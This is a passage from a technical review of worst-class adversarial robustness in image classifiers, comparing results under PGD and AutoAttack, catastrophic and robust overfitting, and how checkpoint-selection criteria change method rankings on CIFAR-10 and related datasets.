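Pethick and colleagues tested networks with PGD-20 and AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255, on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 9,469 training images.

| Dataset and training method | Average, PGD-20 | Average, AutoAttack | Worst class, PGD-20 | Worst class, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 51.4% | 46.4% | 23.5% | 12.6% |
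| CIFAR-10, CFOL | 49.6% | 44.4% | 30.0% | 20.7% |
| Imagenette, standard | 62.9% | 59.1% | 28.5% | 22.5% |
| Imagenette, CFOL | 61.8% | 58.4% | 39.1% | 31.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack lowered the average robust accuracy of standard adversarial training by 5 points and its worst-class robust accuracy by 11 points. Nearly half of the worst-class images that the model had classified correctly under the weaker attack were misclassified under the stronger one. The same pattern appears in the other three rows, though the drops on Imagenette are smaller.

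The table gives 30.0% for CFOL under PGD-20, instead of the main comparison's 32.0%, because the AutoAttack result comes from a different training run. Pethick and colleagues list CFOL's clean accuracies beside its AutoAttack result as 83.42% on average and 73.90% on the worst class, but the run that scored 32.0% had 83.08% and 68.30%. The listed accuracies match a run in the hyperparameter search that used a class-weight step size of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ instead of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ and scored 30.0% under PGD-20. For standard adversarial training, the clean accuracies listed with the AutoAttack result match those in the main comparison.

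If the AutoAttack figures are set against the main comparison instead of the matching run, CFOL's lead appears to shrink slightly, from 8.5 to 8.1 points. Against the matching run, it grows from 6.5 to 8.1 points. On Imagenette, where the same networks appear in both tests, the lead shrinks from 10.6 to 9.3 points.

Each row describes a single network, so these drops may not be typical in size. Wei and colleagues reported a five-run average of 20.1% for standard adversarial training under AutoAttack, well above the 12.6% here, which suggests that an 11-point drop is larger than usual.

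Li and Liu compared more methods. Their own, worst-class adversarial training (WAT), gives more weight to classes with a high loss on held-out images. Cost-sensitive learning also gives classes different weights. One version of fair robust learning (FRL) only reweights classes, and the other also changes their training radius. The PGD attack in these tests takes 100 steps of 0.003, each slightly less than a tenth of the radius, so the steps could cover more than nine radii in total. Neither the step size nor the total distance is an obvious weakness. Li and Liu also ran CW, an attack with a margin loss named after Carlini and Wagner, with the same step size and radius. All figures are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

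| Method | Average, PGD-100 | Average, AutoAttack | Worst class, PGD-100 | Worst class, CW | Worst class, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 51.7% | 48.6% | 25.2% | 24.1% | 21.7% |
| FRL, weights only | 49.0% | 46.1% | 30.8% | 27.8% | 25.4% |
| FRL, weights and radius | 49.2% | 45.9% | 32.0% | 28.1% | 26.1% |
| Cost-sensitive learning | 43.3% | 40.3% | 33.8% | 31.3% | 29.2% |
| WAT | 49.1% | 46.0% | 36.6% | 33.3% | 30.1% |

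AutoAttack lowers average accuracy by about 3 points for every method. Worst-class accuracy falls by 3.5 points with TRADES but by 6.5 with WAT, so the drop in average accuracy doesn't predict the drop in worst-class accuracy.

WAT leads cost-sensitive learning on the worst class by 2.8 points under PGD-100, 2.0 under CW and 0.9 under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack lead amounts to nine images out of 1,000, less than the standard error of one class's accuracy, so it doesn't support a claim that WAT protects the weakest class better. WAT is still the better of the two methods because its average is almost 6 points higher. Its worst-class lead over TRADES also shrinks, from 11.4 to 8.4 points, but remains large.

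The choice of attack can also change how methods rank. On a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, the second version of FRL scores 32.9% and cost-sensitive learning 32.2% under PGD-100, but under AutoAttack FRL scores 28.6% and cost-sensitive learning 29.4%.

The larger falls may occur because methods such as WAT increase the number of weak-class images that only just survive the training attack. PGD with cross-entropy fails on these images because it resembles the training attack, while an attack with another loss succeeds. The CW column fits this explanation, since CW alone accounts for about half of the fall for WAT and less than a third for TRADES. Li and Liu did not test the explanation directly.

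The more recent *TRIX* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2025) proposes a method that trains hard classes against ordinary attacks and easy classes against weaker attacks that each aim at a random wrong class. In its CIFAR-10 results, worst-class accuracy falls from 26.8% under PGD to 23.1% under AutoAttack for TRADES, from 36.5% to 30.2% for DAFA, and from 38.9% to 32.7% for TRIX. DAFA and TRIX, which favour weak classes, again lose more than TRADES does, so their lead over it shrinks. The clean accuracies reported with the PGD and AutoAttack figures differ slightly, so part of each fall may come from differences between runs.

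Medi and colleagues found that, for TRADES, moving from PGD to a stronger attack lowered worst-class accuracy by 3.7 points and average accuracy by 4.7. The worst class therefore does not always lose more points than the average under a stronger attack, because it has fewer to lose. It still lost a larger share of the images classified correctly under PGD, 14% against 9%.

### Larger perturbations

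Increasing an attack's radius also strengthens it. Medi and colleagues attacked a TRADES network with PGD at radii up to 16/255. Accuracy fell gradually for automobiles and trucks and rapidly for cats, birds and deer. This helps explain the results with AutoAttack. Many truck images are far from any decision boundary, so neither a larger radius nor a better search makes much difference to them. Fewer of the cat images that survive a weak attack are that far from one.

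Pethick and colleagues increased the radius from 8/255 to 12/255 in both training and testing, and scaled the attack steps to match. Worst-class accuracy fell from 23.5% to 9.3% for standard adversarial training and from 32.0% to 17.0% for CFOL. They remark that the gap between the methods seems to grow. It does in relative terms, with CFOL going from 1.4 to 1.8 times the accuracy of standard training, but its lead shrinks from 8.5 to 7.7 percentage points. Comparisons across attacks need to include the accuracies themselves, because as accuracies approach zero, ratios tend to exaggerate differences between methods while percentage-point gaps tend to hide them.

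The variance of accuracy between classes has the same problem. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2022) trained a ResNet-18 at a radius of 8/255 and tested it at 16/255. Against the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), average accuracy was 39.0%, with a standard deviation between classes of about 15 points. Against PGD-20, the average was 11.2% and the standard deviation about 7 points. By this measure the network looks fairer under the stronger attack, but only because most classes have little accuracy left.

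### The step size in training

The attack's step size during training changes the network itself, because it determines which perturbed images the network is trained on. The clearest example is single-step training, which replaces the several PGD steps in each update with one FGSM step and therefore takes much less computation. Wong and colleagues showed that it can produce a robust network if the attack starts at a random point within the radius.

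The experiments varied the training step size from 1/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255 and three seeds per setting. Robust accuracy rose until the step reached 10/255, but above about 11/255 it collapsed to 0%, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. The results also include training with the original form of FGSM, which starts from the unaltered image. All robust accuracies were measured under PGD with 50 steps of 2/255 and ten restarts.

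| Single-step training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Random start, step 16/255, early stopping | 70.9% | 40.4% |
| No random start, step 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| No random start, step 8/255, early stopping | 71.1% | 38.9% |

The reach formula helps to explain the limit. With a random start and one step of 8/255, half of the pixel values end up at an edge of the allowed range. That share rises to 63% at 10/255 and 100% at 16/255. A network trained only on corners, where every pixel value is at an edge, can learn to classify those correctly while staying vulnerable to everything between them. Wong and colleagues found that PGD's perturbations lay away from the edges more often on a collapsed network than on one that had not collapsed.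 Starting from the unaltered image with a step equal to the radius also produces corners, and it led to the same failure.

Only a multi-step attack reveals the collapse. Clean accuracy was highest, at 86.1%, in one of the runs with no robustness, and the network has learned to resist the single-step attack used in training. The collapse develops within a couple of epochs and affects the training images too, whereas in robust overfitting, robust accuracy on the training images continues to rise.

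Early stopping saves a usable network from before the collapse, but it makes the training method look more stable than it is. A results table with only the early-stopped figures would show 40.4% for a step of 16/255 and 46.1% for a step of 10/255. A reader would assume that both settings work and differ moderately, although one of them ends in total failure. The 15-point loss of clean accuracy suggests that training stopped long before the network was fully trained.

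Chance also affects whether a run collapses, so a single good run is weak evidence that a single-step method works. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues trained ten networks with an older single-step method that used a different random start and a smaller step. Robust accuracy averaged 35%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs must have failed almost completely while others did well. Their own version averaged 86%, with a standard deviation of less than 1 point.

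When average robust accuracy is exactly 0%, every class is also at 0%. Before that, classes could fail at different times, so worst-class accuracy might reach zero while the average still looked acceptable. Wong and colleagues report only averages, so their experiments do not show whether this happens.

Multi-step adversarial training can also become less favourable to weak classes as its attack gets stronger. Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 at four attack radii and tested each with FGSM at 16/255.

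| Training radius | Average | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 28.9% | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% |
| 8/255 | 37.7% | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% |
| 12/255 | 39.4% | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| 16/255 | 41.3% | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% |

Average accuracy rose by 12 points, while accuracy on cats and on deer each fell by about 4. A researcher who chose the training radius by average accuracy would therefore pick the network that does worst on cats. However, its true accuracy on cats is probably well below the measured 7.8%, because the test attack is weak. Against PGD-20, the same network's average drops from 41.3% to 23.9%.

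These results support CFA's choice to give hard classes a smaller training radius. DAFA and TRIX give hard classes a larger radius and also raise worst-class accuracy. However, both methods also reweight the classes, so their success does not prove that a larger radius alone helps hard classes.

### Choosing with a weak attack and reporting a strong one

AutoAttack is slow, and a training run can produce 200 checkpoints. Researchers therefore often compare checkpoints with a short PGD attack and run AutoAttack only on the one they keep. For a given class, the accuracy under the weak attack is

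$$R^{\text{weak}} = R^{\text{strong}} + g,$$

where $g$ is the share of images that survive the weak attack but not the strong one. (This assumes that the strong attack also breaks every image that the weak one does.) A checkpoint can score well because it is robust or because the weak attack happens to work badly on it, and choosing the highest score rewards both.

Suppose one checkpoint has a worst-class accuracy of 30% under PGD and 24% under AutoAttack, and another has 29% and 26%. Selection with PGD keeps the first, which is 2 points worse under AutoAttack. A larger held-out set would reduce sampling noise but would not correct this, because $g$ is a property of the network and the attack and appears again on new images.

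It is uncertain how much $g$ varies between checkpoints of the same run. Across the methods Li and Liu compared, it ranged from 3.5 to 6.5 points for worst-class accuracy, but only from 2.9 to 3.2 points for average accuracy. If $g$ varies similarly between checkpoints, a weak attack is a much less reliable guide to worst-class accuracy than to average accuracy.

Selecting a checkpoint with a weak attack does not invalidate the final AutoAttack figure, provided that AutoAttack runs on test images that were not used for the selection. The figure still describes the network that the researcher kept, even if a better one was available. A comparison between methods can still be unfair, because the selection may lower one method's figure more than the other's. The problem is worse if the researcher also reports the weak attack's figure, because the selection favours the checkpoints whose robustness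 that attack overstates most.

Wong and colleagues decided when to stop training by running PGD with 5 steps and one start on a single batch of 128 training images, but they reported accuracy under 50 steps and ten restarts. The short attack was enough for its purpose of detecting a sudden fall in accuracy to zero. This check could not have ranked checkpoints by worst-class accuracy, because a batch of that size contains only about 13 images of each CIFAR-10 class.

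A better attack for selection need not be as slow as AutoAttack. In the comparison above, GAMA-PGD came within about half a point of AutoAttack with 100 steps and a single start, while 1,000 steps of ordinary PGD left a gap of more than 5 points. Changing the loss therefore reduces $g$ with less computation than adding steps, although those figures are averages and the remaining gap on the weakest class could be larger.

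## How does the length of training change worst-class robustness?

In a 200-epoch run of adversarial training, the network is usually most robust about halfway through. Its robust accuracy on new images then falls, an effect called robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter named the effect in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) and found it on every dataset they tried.

### Robust overfitting

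The timing of the decline depends on the learning rate, which scales the size of each change to the network's weights. Rice and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a schedule that cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, robust accuracy under PGD-10 jumped to 56.8%, but by the end of training it had dropped to 48.6%. It probably dropped because small updates let the network fit individual images, whereas large updates keep disturbing what it has learned about them. With schedules that lowered the learning rate more smoothly, robust accuracy followed a smoother curve and peaked lower, but it still declined afterwards.

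The table gives average robust accuracy under PGD. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Radius | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The last column averages the final five epochs. On ImageNet, the results from those epochs had a standard deviation of 9 points, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

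Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting on a smaller CIFAR-10 network. Early stopping gave 53.1% robust accuracy. Training to the end gave 51.2% with cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and 50.9% with mixup, which blends pairs of images. Penalties on large weights did worse. Wider networks were more robust at both the best and the last checkpoint, but the gap between the two remained.

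Early stopping also explains much of the advantage that researchers had credited to the new loss in TRADES. Its published robust accuracy of 56.6% came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, they got 49.4%. Standard adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% on the same architecture under the same kind of attack.

### Best and last checkpoints on the weakest class

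Rice and colleagues report only averages across classes. The most useful comparison for the worst class comes from the CFA experiments on CIFAR-10 by Wei and colleagues, who divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 100 and 150. The table gives results under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest sum of average and worst-class robust accuracy, and "last" is the one after epoch 200. "Averaging" is ordinary weight averaging over every checkpoint from epoch 50 on.

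| Method | Average, best | Average, last | Worst class, best | Worst class, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7% | 43.0% | 20.1% | 15.5% |
| Standard + averaging | 49.6% | 44.3% | 21.3% | 18.1% |
| Standard + CFA | 50.1% | 47.7% | 24.4% | 20.5% |
| TRADES | 48.3% | 46.9% | 21.7% | 18.5% |
| TRADES + averaging | 49.7% | 48.3% | 24.2% | 20.7% |
| TRADES + CFA | 50.1% | 49.3% | 26.5% | 21.5% |
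| FRL | 45.9% | 44.7% | 25.4% | 23.1% |
| FRL + averaging | 46.1% | 44.9% | 25.6% | 24.5% |

With every method in the table, robust accuracy fell by a larger share on the worst class than on average, though not always by more points (see the second row). Standard adversarial training lost 3.7 points on average and 4.6 on the worst class, which were 8% of its average robust accuracy and 23% of its worst-class robust accuracy.

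Clean accuracy does not reveal this problem. Between the best and last checkpoints of standard training, it rose from 82.3% to 84.1% on average and from 63.9% to 65.1% for the class with the lowest clean accuracy.

Part of the decline could come from how the best checkpoint was chosen. Around the peak of standard training, worst-class robust accuracy can change by nearly 10 points from one epoch to the next, so some drop from the best checkpoint would appear even if the underlying accuracy stayed flat.

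The CFA rows suggest that picking lucky peaks does not explain the whole drop. With CFA's weight averaging, worst-class robust accuracy changed by less than 1 point between neighbouring epochs, so there were few such peaks to pick. It still fell by 3.9 points with standard training and by 5.0 with TRADES.

Weight averaging does not prevent the decline because early checkpoints soon contribute almost nothing to the average. At each step, Wei and colleagues kept 85% of the old average and added 15% of the new weights, so the 20 most recent checkpoints make up 96% of the average. By epoch 200, ordinary averaging combines almost only overfitted networks. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, noticed the same problem with average robust accuracy. Some overfitted checkpoints must also have passed CFA's 20% filter, since otherwise the averaged network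 would have stopped changing. The filter relied on a held-out set with only 100 images per class, which gives a standard error of 4 percentage points at the threshold.

### How stopping time reverses a ranking

At the best checkpoint, TRADES with CFA has a worst-class robust accuracy of 26.5%, compared with 25.6% for FRL with weight averaging. At the last checkpoint, CFA falls to 21.5% and FRL to 24.5%. A researcher would therefore recommend CFA for protecting the weakest class if they stopped training early, but FRL if they trained to the end.

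FRL's later lead of 3 points is much safer than CFA's early lead of nine images. The standard deviation between runs was 0.3 to 0.4 points for both methods, so five runs each are enough to separate them at either checkpoint. However, all runs used the same test images, and CFA's early lead could easily vanish on another test set. CFA's average robust accuracy stays about 4 points higher throughout, so FRL is the better choice at the end only for someone who cares mainly about the worst class.

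Stopping time also affects how much CFA seems to add to TRADES. CFA raised worst-class robustness over TRADES with ordinary averaging by 2.3 points at the best checkpoint and 0.8 at the last. With standard adversarial training, the gain shrank less, from 3.1 points to 2.4.

A comparison that mixes the two columns can be misleading. Standard training with CFA beats plain standard training by 4.3 points when both use the best checkpoint. If only the CFA network used early stopping, the gain would appear to be 8.9 points.

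### Training radius and time

Wei and colleagues attribute FRL's late lead to its training radius. FRL further trains an already robust network, with a larger radius and more weight for the classes that lag behind. CFA usually gives those classes a radius smaller than 8/255. According to Wei and colleagues, a larger radius hurts hard classes when the network is at its peak but limits overfitting on them later.

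As evidence, they trained eight networks on CIFAR-10 with radii from 2/255 to 16/255, using the same radius for all classes within a network. They tested all eight with PGD-10 at 8/255 and averaged each class's robust accuracy over epochs 101 to 120 and over epochs 181 to 200. In epochs 101 to 120, easy classes did better with a larger training radius, but birds, cats and deer got worse once it exceeded 8/255. In epochs 181 to 200, every class did better with a larger training radius.

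Averaging over 20 epochs makes these results less dependent on lucky checkpoints. But PGD-10 is a weak attack, and changing the radius for all classes at once cannot isolate the effect of the radius used for cats. Cats may do worse at a large radius because the network predicts "dog" more often. Adding only CFA's class-wise radii to standard training gives somewhat more direct evidence. This raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 20.1% to 22.8% at the best checkpoint, although easy classes received a larger radius at the same time.

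Wei and colleagues also offer a theoretical model with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each example has one robust feature $x_1$, which equals $y$ with probability $p_y$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, which are normally distributed around $\eta y$ for a small $\eta$. An attack can push the weak features towards the wrong class but cannot change $x_1$. The classifier is

$$f_w(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(x_1 + \frac{x_2 + \dots + x_{d+1}}{w}\right),$$

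so a larger $w$ means more reliance on the robust feature. Stronger training attacks lead to a larger $w$. The hard class has the lower $p_y$, and the robust accuracy of class $y$ is

$$R_y(w) = p_y\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{w - d\eta}{\sqrt d}\right) + (1-p_y)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-w - d\eta}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

As $w$ grows, $R_y$ rises towards $p_y$ for both classes, but more slowly for the hard one. The hard class also loses more clean accuracy once $w$ is large. The model therefore explains why a stronger training attack gives a hard class a worse trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. It does not explain why robust accuracy on birds, cats and deer fell at the peak, because in the model a stronger attack always increases robust accuracy. It also cannot explain overfitting, because it has no finite training set.

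A different theory does allow robust accuracy to fall. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) bound robust error, much as TRADES does, by the sum of clean error and susceptibility, the share of examples on which an attack can change the prediction. They proved that when a linear classifier has few training examples, a larger training radius can raise clean error by more than it lowers susceptibility. Hard classes might suffer from the same trade-off. However, the result concerns attacks that remove information about the object, such as masks or motion blur, and pixel changes of up to 8/255 do not remove that information.

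The claim that a larger radius limits late overfitting also needs qualification. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, report that overfitting is slight at a radius of 2/255 and gets worse up to 8/255. Only above that does it weaken:

| Training radius | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Loss in points | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
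| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10% |

Accuracy drops steeply down the table, which suggests that each network was attacked at the radius used to train it. If so, the networks trained at larger radii lost fewer points mainly because they had less accuracy to lose.

CFA's hard classes mostly train with attack radii below 8/255, and a smaller radius goes with less overfitting on average. Their low robust accuracy at the end of training may therefore come from never having learned to resist strong attacks, rather than from overfitting. Results on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, are also evidence against a general link between CFA and late decline. With a radius of 4/255, accuracy on the weakest 20% of classes fell from 3.6% to 1.6% under standard training, but only from 5.5% to 5.2% under TRADES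 with CFA. Wei and colleagues did not include FRL in that comparison.

FRL may also stay more robust late in training because it gives hard classes more weight or starts from a trained network. Separating these causes would require FRL runs with and without the larger radius, each tested at early and late checkpoints. In Li and Liu's ResNet-18 results, the version with the larger radius was only 0.7 points better on the worst class under AutoAttack.

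### What the network loses late in training

Wei, Guo and Wang propose that robust overfitting comes from losing features that several classes share. For example, recognising wheels, which both cars and trucks have, helps a network rule out birds and frogs, but it also raises the score for "truck" when the picture shows a car. Early in training, this harm is small compared with the benefit. Later, when the training loss is already low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that belong to only one class and by memorising images.

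To measure this, they computed how much each internal feature contributes to the score of the correct class under attack. They then averaged these contributions over the images of each class and compared the classes by cosine similarity. The sum of the positive similarities across all pairs of classes was 25.6 at the best checkpoint and 9.0 at the last. In one example, the best checkpoint used the whole car, including its wheels, while the last used only the roof and misclassified the image.

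Shared features and robust accuracy decline together, but memorisation could cause both. Knowledge distillation provides better evidence that losing shared features lowers robust accuracy. In distillation, a network learns from another network's predicted probabilities instead of a single correct label, and these probabilities can reflect that a car looks a little like a truck. With distillation, shared features barely declined and the network overfitted less. If the explanation is right, classes with close neighbours, such as cats and dogs, might lose the most robust accuracy. The reported accuracies are averages across classes, so they cannot confirm this.

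Earlier work suggests that difficult images contribute to overfitting. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) divided the CIFAR-10 training images into ten groups by difficulty. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the harder groups while robust error on the test set rose. Weak classes probably contain more of these hard images, which would make them more prone to overfitting than other classes.

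### Generated data and longer training

A larger training set can remove robust overfitting, at least on average. Rebuffi and colleagues found that it disappeared when they added 500,000 real images with automatically assigned labels. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used images generated by a diffusion model. They trained a large network on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with TRADES and weight averaging, and tested it with AutoAttack.

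| Generated images | Best epoch | Average, best | Average, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Every epoch had 50,000 images. When training included generated images, they made up 35,000 of these, so the network saw 14 million generated images over the whole run, counting repeats. With a pool of 100,000 generated images, each appeared about 140 times and robust overfitting was still severe, but with a pool of 500,000, each appeared 28 times and the overfitting disappeared.

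In separate runs with 20 million generated images, longer training continued to help. Average robust accuracy at the last checkpoint rose from 63.8% after 400 epochs to 67.3% after 2,400. Stopping the longer run at its best epoch, 2,358, would have gained only 0.01 points. Real images made up a fifth of each epoch, so the network trained on each one about 480 times over 2,400 epochs. Without generated data, it trained on each one 400 times in a 400-epoch run and lost almost 10 points after its peak. Repeating the real images is therefore harmless, at least for average robust accuracy, when most of the training data is new or rarely repeated.

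The stopping time can still matter when training uses more data. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 automatically labelled images, average robust accuracy showed no severe overfitting but varied widely between epochs, with a best of 59.8% and an average of 52.9% over the last five epochs. It is also possible to avoid a decline without extra data. Rebuffi and colleagues combined weight averaging with CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another, and average robust accuracy rose until the end of training.

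None of these figures is broken down by class, so the worst class could have become less robust even where the average was stable. If the weakest of ten classes lost 3 points and each of the others gained a third of a point, the average would not change. TRADES with CFA showed a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, losing 0.8 points on average and 5.0 on the worst class. Generated images could also be less useful for hard classes. Wang and colleagues label each image with the class they asked the generator for, so an image meant to show a cat would be labelled a cat even if it looked more like a dog.

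Current training methods still use generated data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) combines diffusion-generated data with training the classifier to match diffusion models' internal representations, and reports gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether worst-class robustness also stops declining when networks train on millions of generated images.

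The closest recent evidence is indirect. Some of the CIFAR-10 models that Shah and colleagues examined had trained on generated data, and across their whole set, models with higher average robustness tended to have larger gaps between classes. Their certified scores are for finished models, so they don't show when a gap arose. Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness is essential for robustness*, found that making hard training examples more varied narrows the gap. Their method raised average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.1 points and worst-class robust accuracy by 4.5. This suggests that for weak classes, it matters which extra images are added as well as how many.

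## Should the average or the worst class decide which checkpoint is kept?

Wei and colleagues measured robust accuracy at each epoch of a standard adversarial training run on CIFAR-10. Average robust accuracy peaked at 53.2% at epoch 108, when the worst class was at 23.5%. Two epochs later, the average was 52.6% and the worst class was at 28.1%. Early stopping usually keeps the checkpoint with the best average, which in this run gains 0.6 points on average but loses 4.6 points on the worst class.

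The worst class improved, but the other nine got worse on average. Average accuracy over the ten classes fell by 0.6 points, which is a total of 6 points. The class that was worst at epoch 108 rose by at least 4.6 points, so the other nine lost at least 10.6 points in total, an average of about 1.2 each. Epoch 110 is the better choice only for someone who cares more about the weakest class than about the rest.

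Between epochs 101 and 120, many neighbouring checkpoints differed by nearly 10 points in worst-class accuracy, while average accuracy changed by less than 1 point. Sampling error is too small to explain this if the accuracies come from the full test set. When two checkpoints give different results on 20% of a class's 1,000 images, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 1.4 points. Most of the fluctuation is therefore probably real. Each epoch may shift the boundary between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, so that one class gains roughly what the other loses and the average barely changes.

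Checkpoints near the peak have almost the same average accuracy but differ widely in worst-class accuracy. A researcher who uses the average to decide when to stop therefore gets a worst-class accuracy that depends largely on chance.

### The same methods under two stopping rules

In the main results of their CIFAR-10 comparison, Pethick and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest average robust accuracy on a held-out set. In an appendix, they kept the one with the highest worst-class robust accuracy instead. Besides CFOL and LCVaR, the comparison includes focused online learning (FOL), which samples hard images more often regardless of their class. All figures are test accuracies under PGD-20.

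| Method | Average, stopped on average | Worst class, stopped on average | Average, stopped on worst class | Worst class, stopped on worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.4% | 23.5% | 49.1% | 28.6% |
| CFOL | 50.1% | 32.0% | 49.4% | 32.6% |
| LCVaR | 51.7% | 24.4% | 51.3% | 24.5% |
| FOL | 51.1% | 23.7% | 49.8% | 27.8% |

Under the new stopping rule, CFOL's lead over standard adversarial training on the worst class falls from 8.5 points to 4.0. Standard training gains 5.1 points on the worst class from the rule alone, which is 60% of CFOL's apparent lead, but loses 2.3 points of average robust accuracy.

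Even when CFOL stops on average accuracy, it still beats standard training stopped on worst-class accuracy, with 50.1% against 49.1% on average and 32.0% against 28.6% on the worst class. When both methods stop on the worst class instead of the average, CFOL's benefit looks smaller, but CFOL no longer lowers average accuracy.

The other two methods, LCVaR and FOL, do worse. When the checkpoint is chosen by the average, LCVaR beats standard training on the worst class by 0.9 points and FOL beats it by 0.2. When the checkpoint is chosen by the worst class, LCVaR trails standard training by 4.1 points and FOL trails it by 0.8. A paper that reported only the first set of results could present both methods as small improvements for the worst class, although standard training does better than either when its checkpoint is chosen by the worst class.

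These results come from single runs. With stopping on the average, CFOL's worst-class accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.2 points across three seeds, so a lead of 4.0 points in one pair of runs is weak evidence. Pethick and colleagues did not repeat the comparison over several seeds with stopping on the worst class. Doing so would also show whether some of the spread between seeds comes from where each run stopped.

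The paper concludes that CFOL's results differ little between the two rules, so researchers who use it can leave their usual training setup unchanged. The table supports this, but it does not justify choosing checkpoints by the average when comparing CFOL with other methods, because the baseline's result depends heavily on the rule.

On CIFAR-100, early stopping on worst-class accuracy did more harm than good for standard training. Worst-class accuracy rose from 0% to 2%, a gain of two test images, but accuracy on the weakest twenty classes fell from 6.5% to 5.4%, a loss of 21 images, and average accuracy fell from 28.2% to 26.2%. LCVaR and FOL also gained one or two images on the worst class and lost accuracy on the weakest twenty. When worst-class accuracy is near zero, a single held-out image can decide which checkpoint is kept, and that checkpoint need not be better for weak classes in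 general.

### What each criterion favours

The average, the worst class and the sum that Wei and colleagues used are all special cases of one score:

$$S_\lambda = R_{\text{avg}} + \lambda R_{\text{worst}}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ ranks checkpoints by average accuracy, $\lambda = 1$ ranks them by the sum of average and worst-class accuracy, and a very large $\lambda$ ranks them by worst-class accuracy, with the average only breaking ties. $\lambda$ is the number of points of average accuracy a researcher would give up for one point of worst-class accuracy.

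The sum strongly favours the worst class, because that class also counts towards the average. With $K$ equally large classes, the worst class has a weight of $1 + 1/K$ and every other class has a weight of $1/K$. An image from the worst class therefore counts 11 times as much as any other image on CIFAR-10, and 101 times as much on CIFAR-100. Near the peak, the worst class also fluctuates far more than the average, so the sum will usually rank checkpoints much as the worst class alone does.

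Worst-class accuracy and the sum of average and worst-class accuracy favor different checkpoints when the average falls by more than the worst class improves. In the opening example, moving from epoch 108 to epoch 110 loses 0.13 points of average accuracy for each point gained in the worst class. In the CFOL comparison, stopping on the worst class lost 0.45 points of average accuracy per point gained for standard training and 1.25 for CFOL. The sum would therefore accept the first two exchanges and reject the third.

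Li and Liu proposed another way to combine the two figures. Their measure $\rho$ compares a method with a baseline by taking the relative gain on the worst class and subtracting the relative loss on average:

$$\rho = \frac{R_{\text{worst}} - R_{\text{worst}}^{\text{base}}}{R_{\text{worst}}^{\text{base}}} - \frac{R_{\text{avg}}^{\text{base}} - R_{\text{avg}}}{R_{\text{avg}}^{\text{base}}}.$$

Dividing by the baseline makes $\rho$ unstable when the baseline is close to zero, and undefined when it is zero. On CIFAR-100, the TRADES network scored 1% on the worst class under the CW attack, and the version of FRL that only reweights classes scored 2%. That difference of one test image gives $\rho = 0.90$, even though FRL's average was 2.5 points lower. On CIFAR-10, WAT improved the worst class by 9.2 points, or 92 images, but its $\rho$ was only 0.33.

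The choice of criterion also matters for hyperparameters. Li and Liu trained WAT on CIFAR-10 with four class-weight step sizes and tested each network with AutoAttack:

| Class-weight step size | Average | Worst class | Sum | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47.7% | 22.6% | 70.3 | 0.021 |
| 0.05 | 47.1% | 28.1% | 75.2 | 0.262 |
| 0.1 | 46.0% | 30.1% | 76.1 | 0.334 |
| 0.5 | 44.0% | 31.1% | 75.1 | 0.337 |

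The average is highest at 0.01, a setting that improves the worst class by only 0.9 points over TRADES. A researcher who tuned WAT on the average would conclude that it hardly works. The worst class is highest at 0.5 and the sum at 0.1, while $\rho$ barely separates these two. (These are reported results, so they only illustrate the criteria. An actual choice should use held-out images.)

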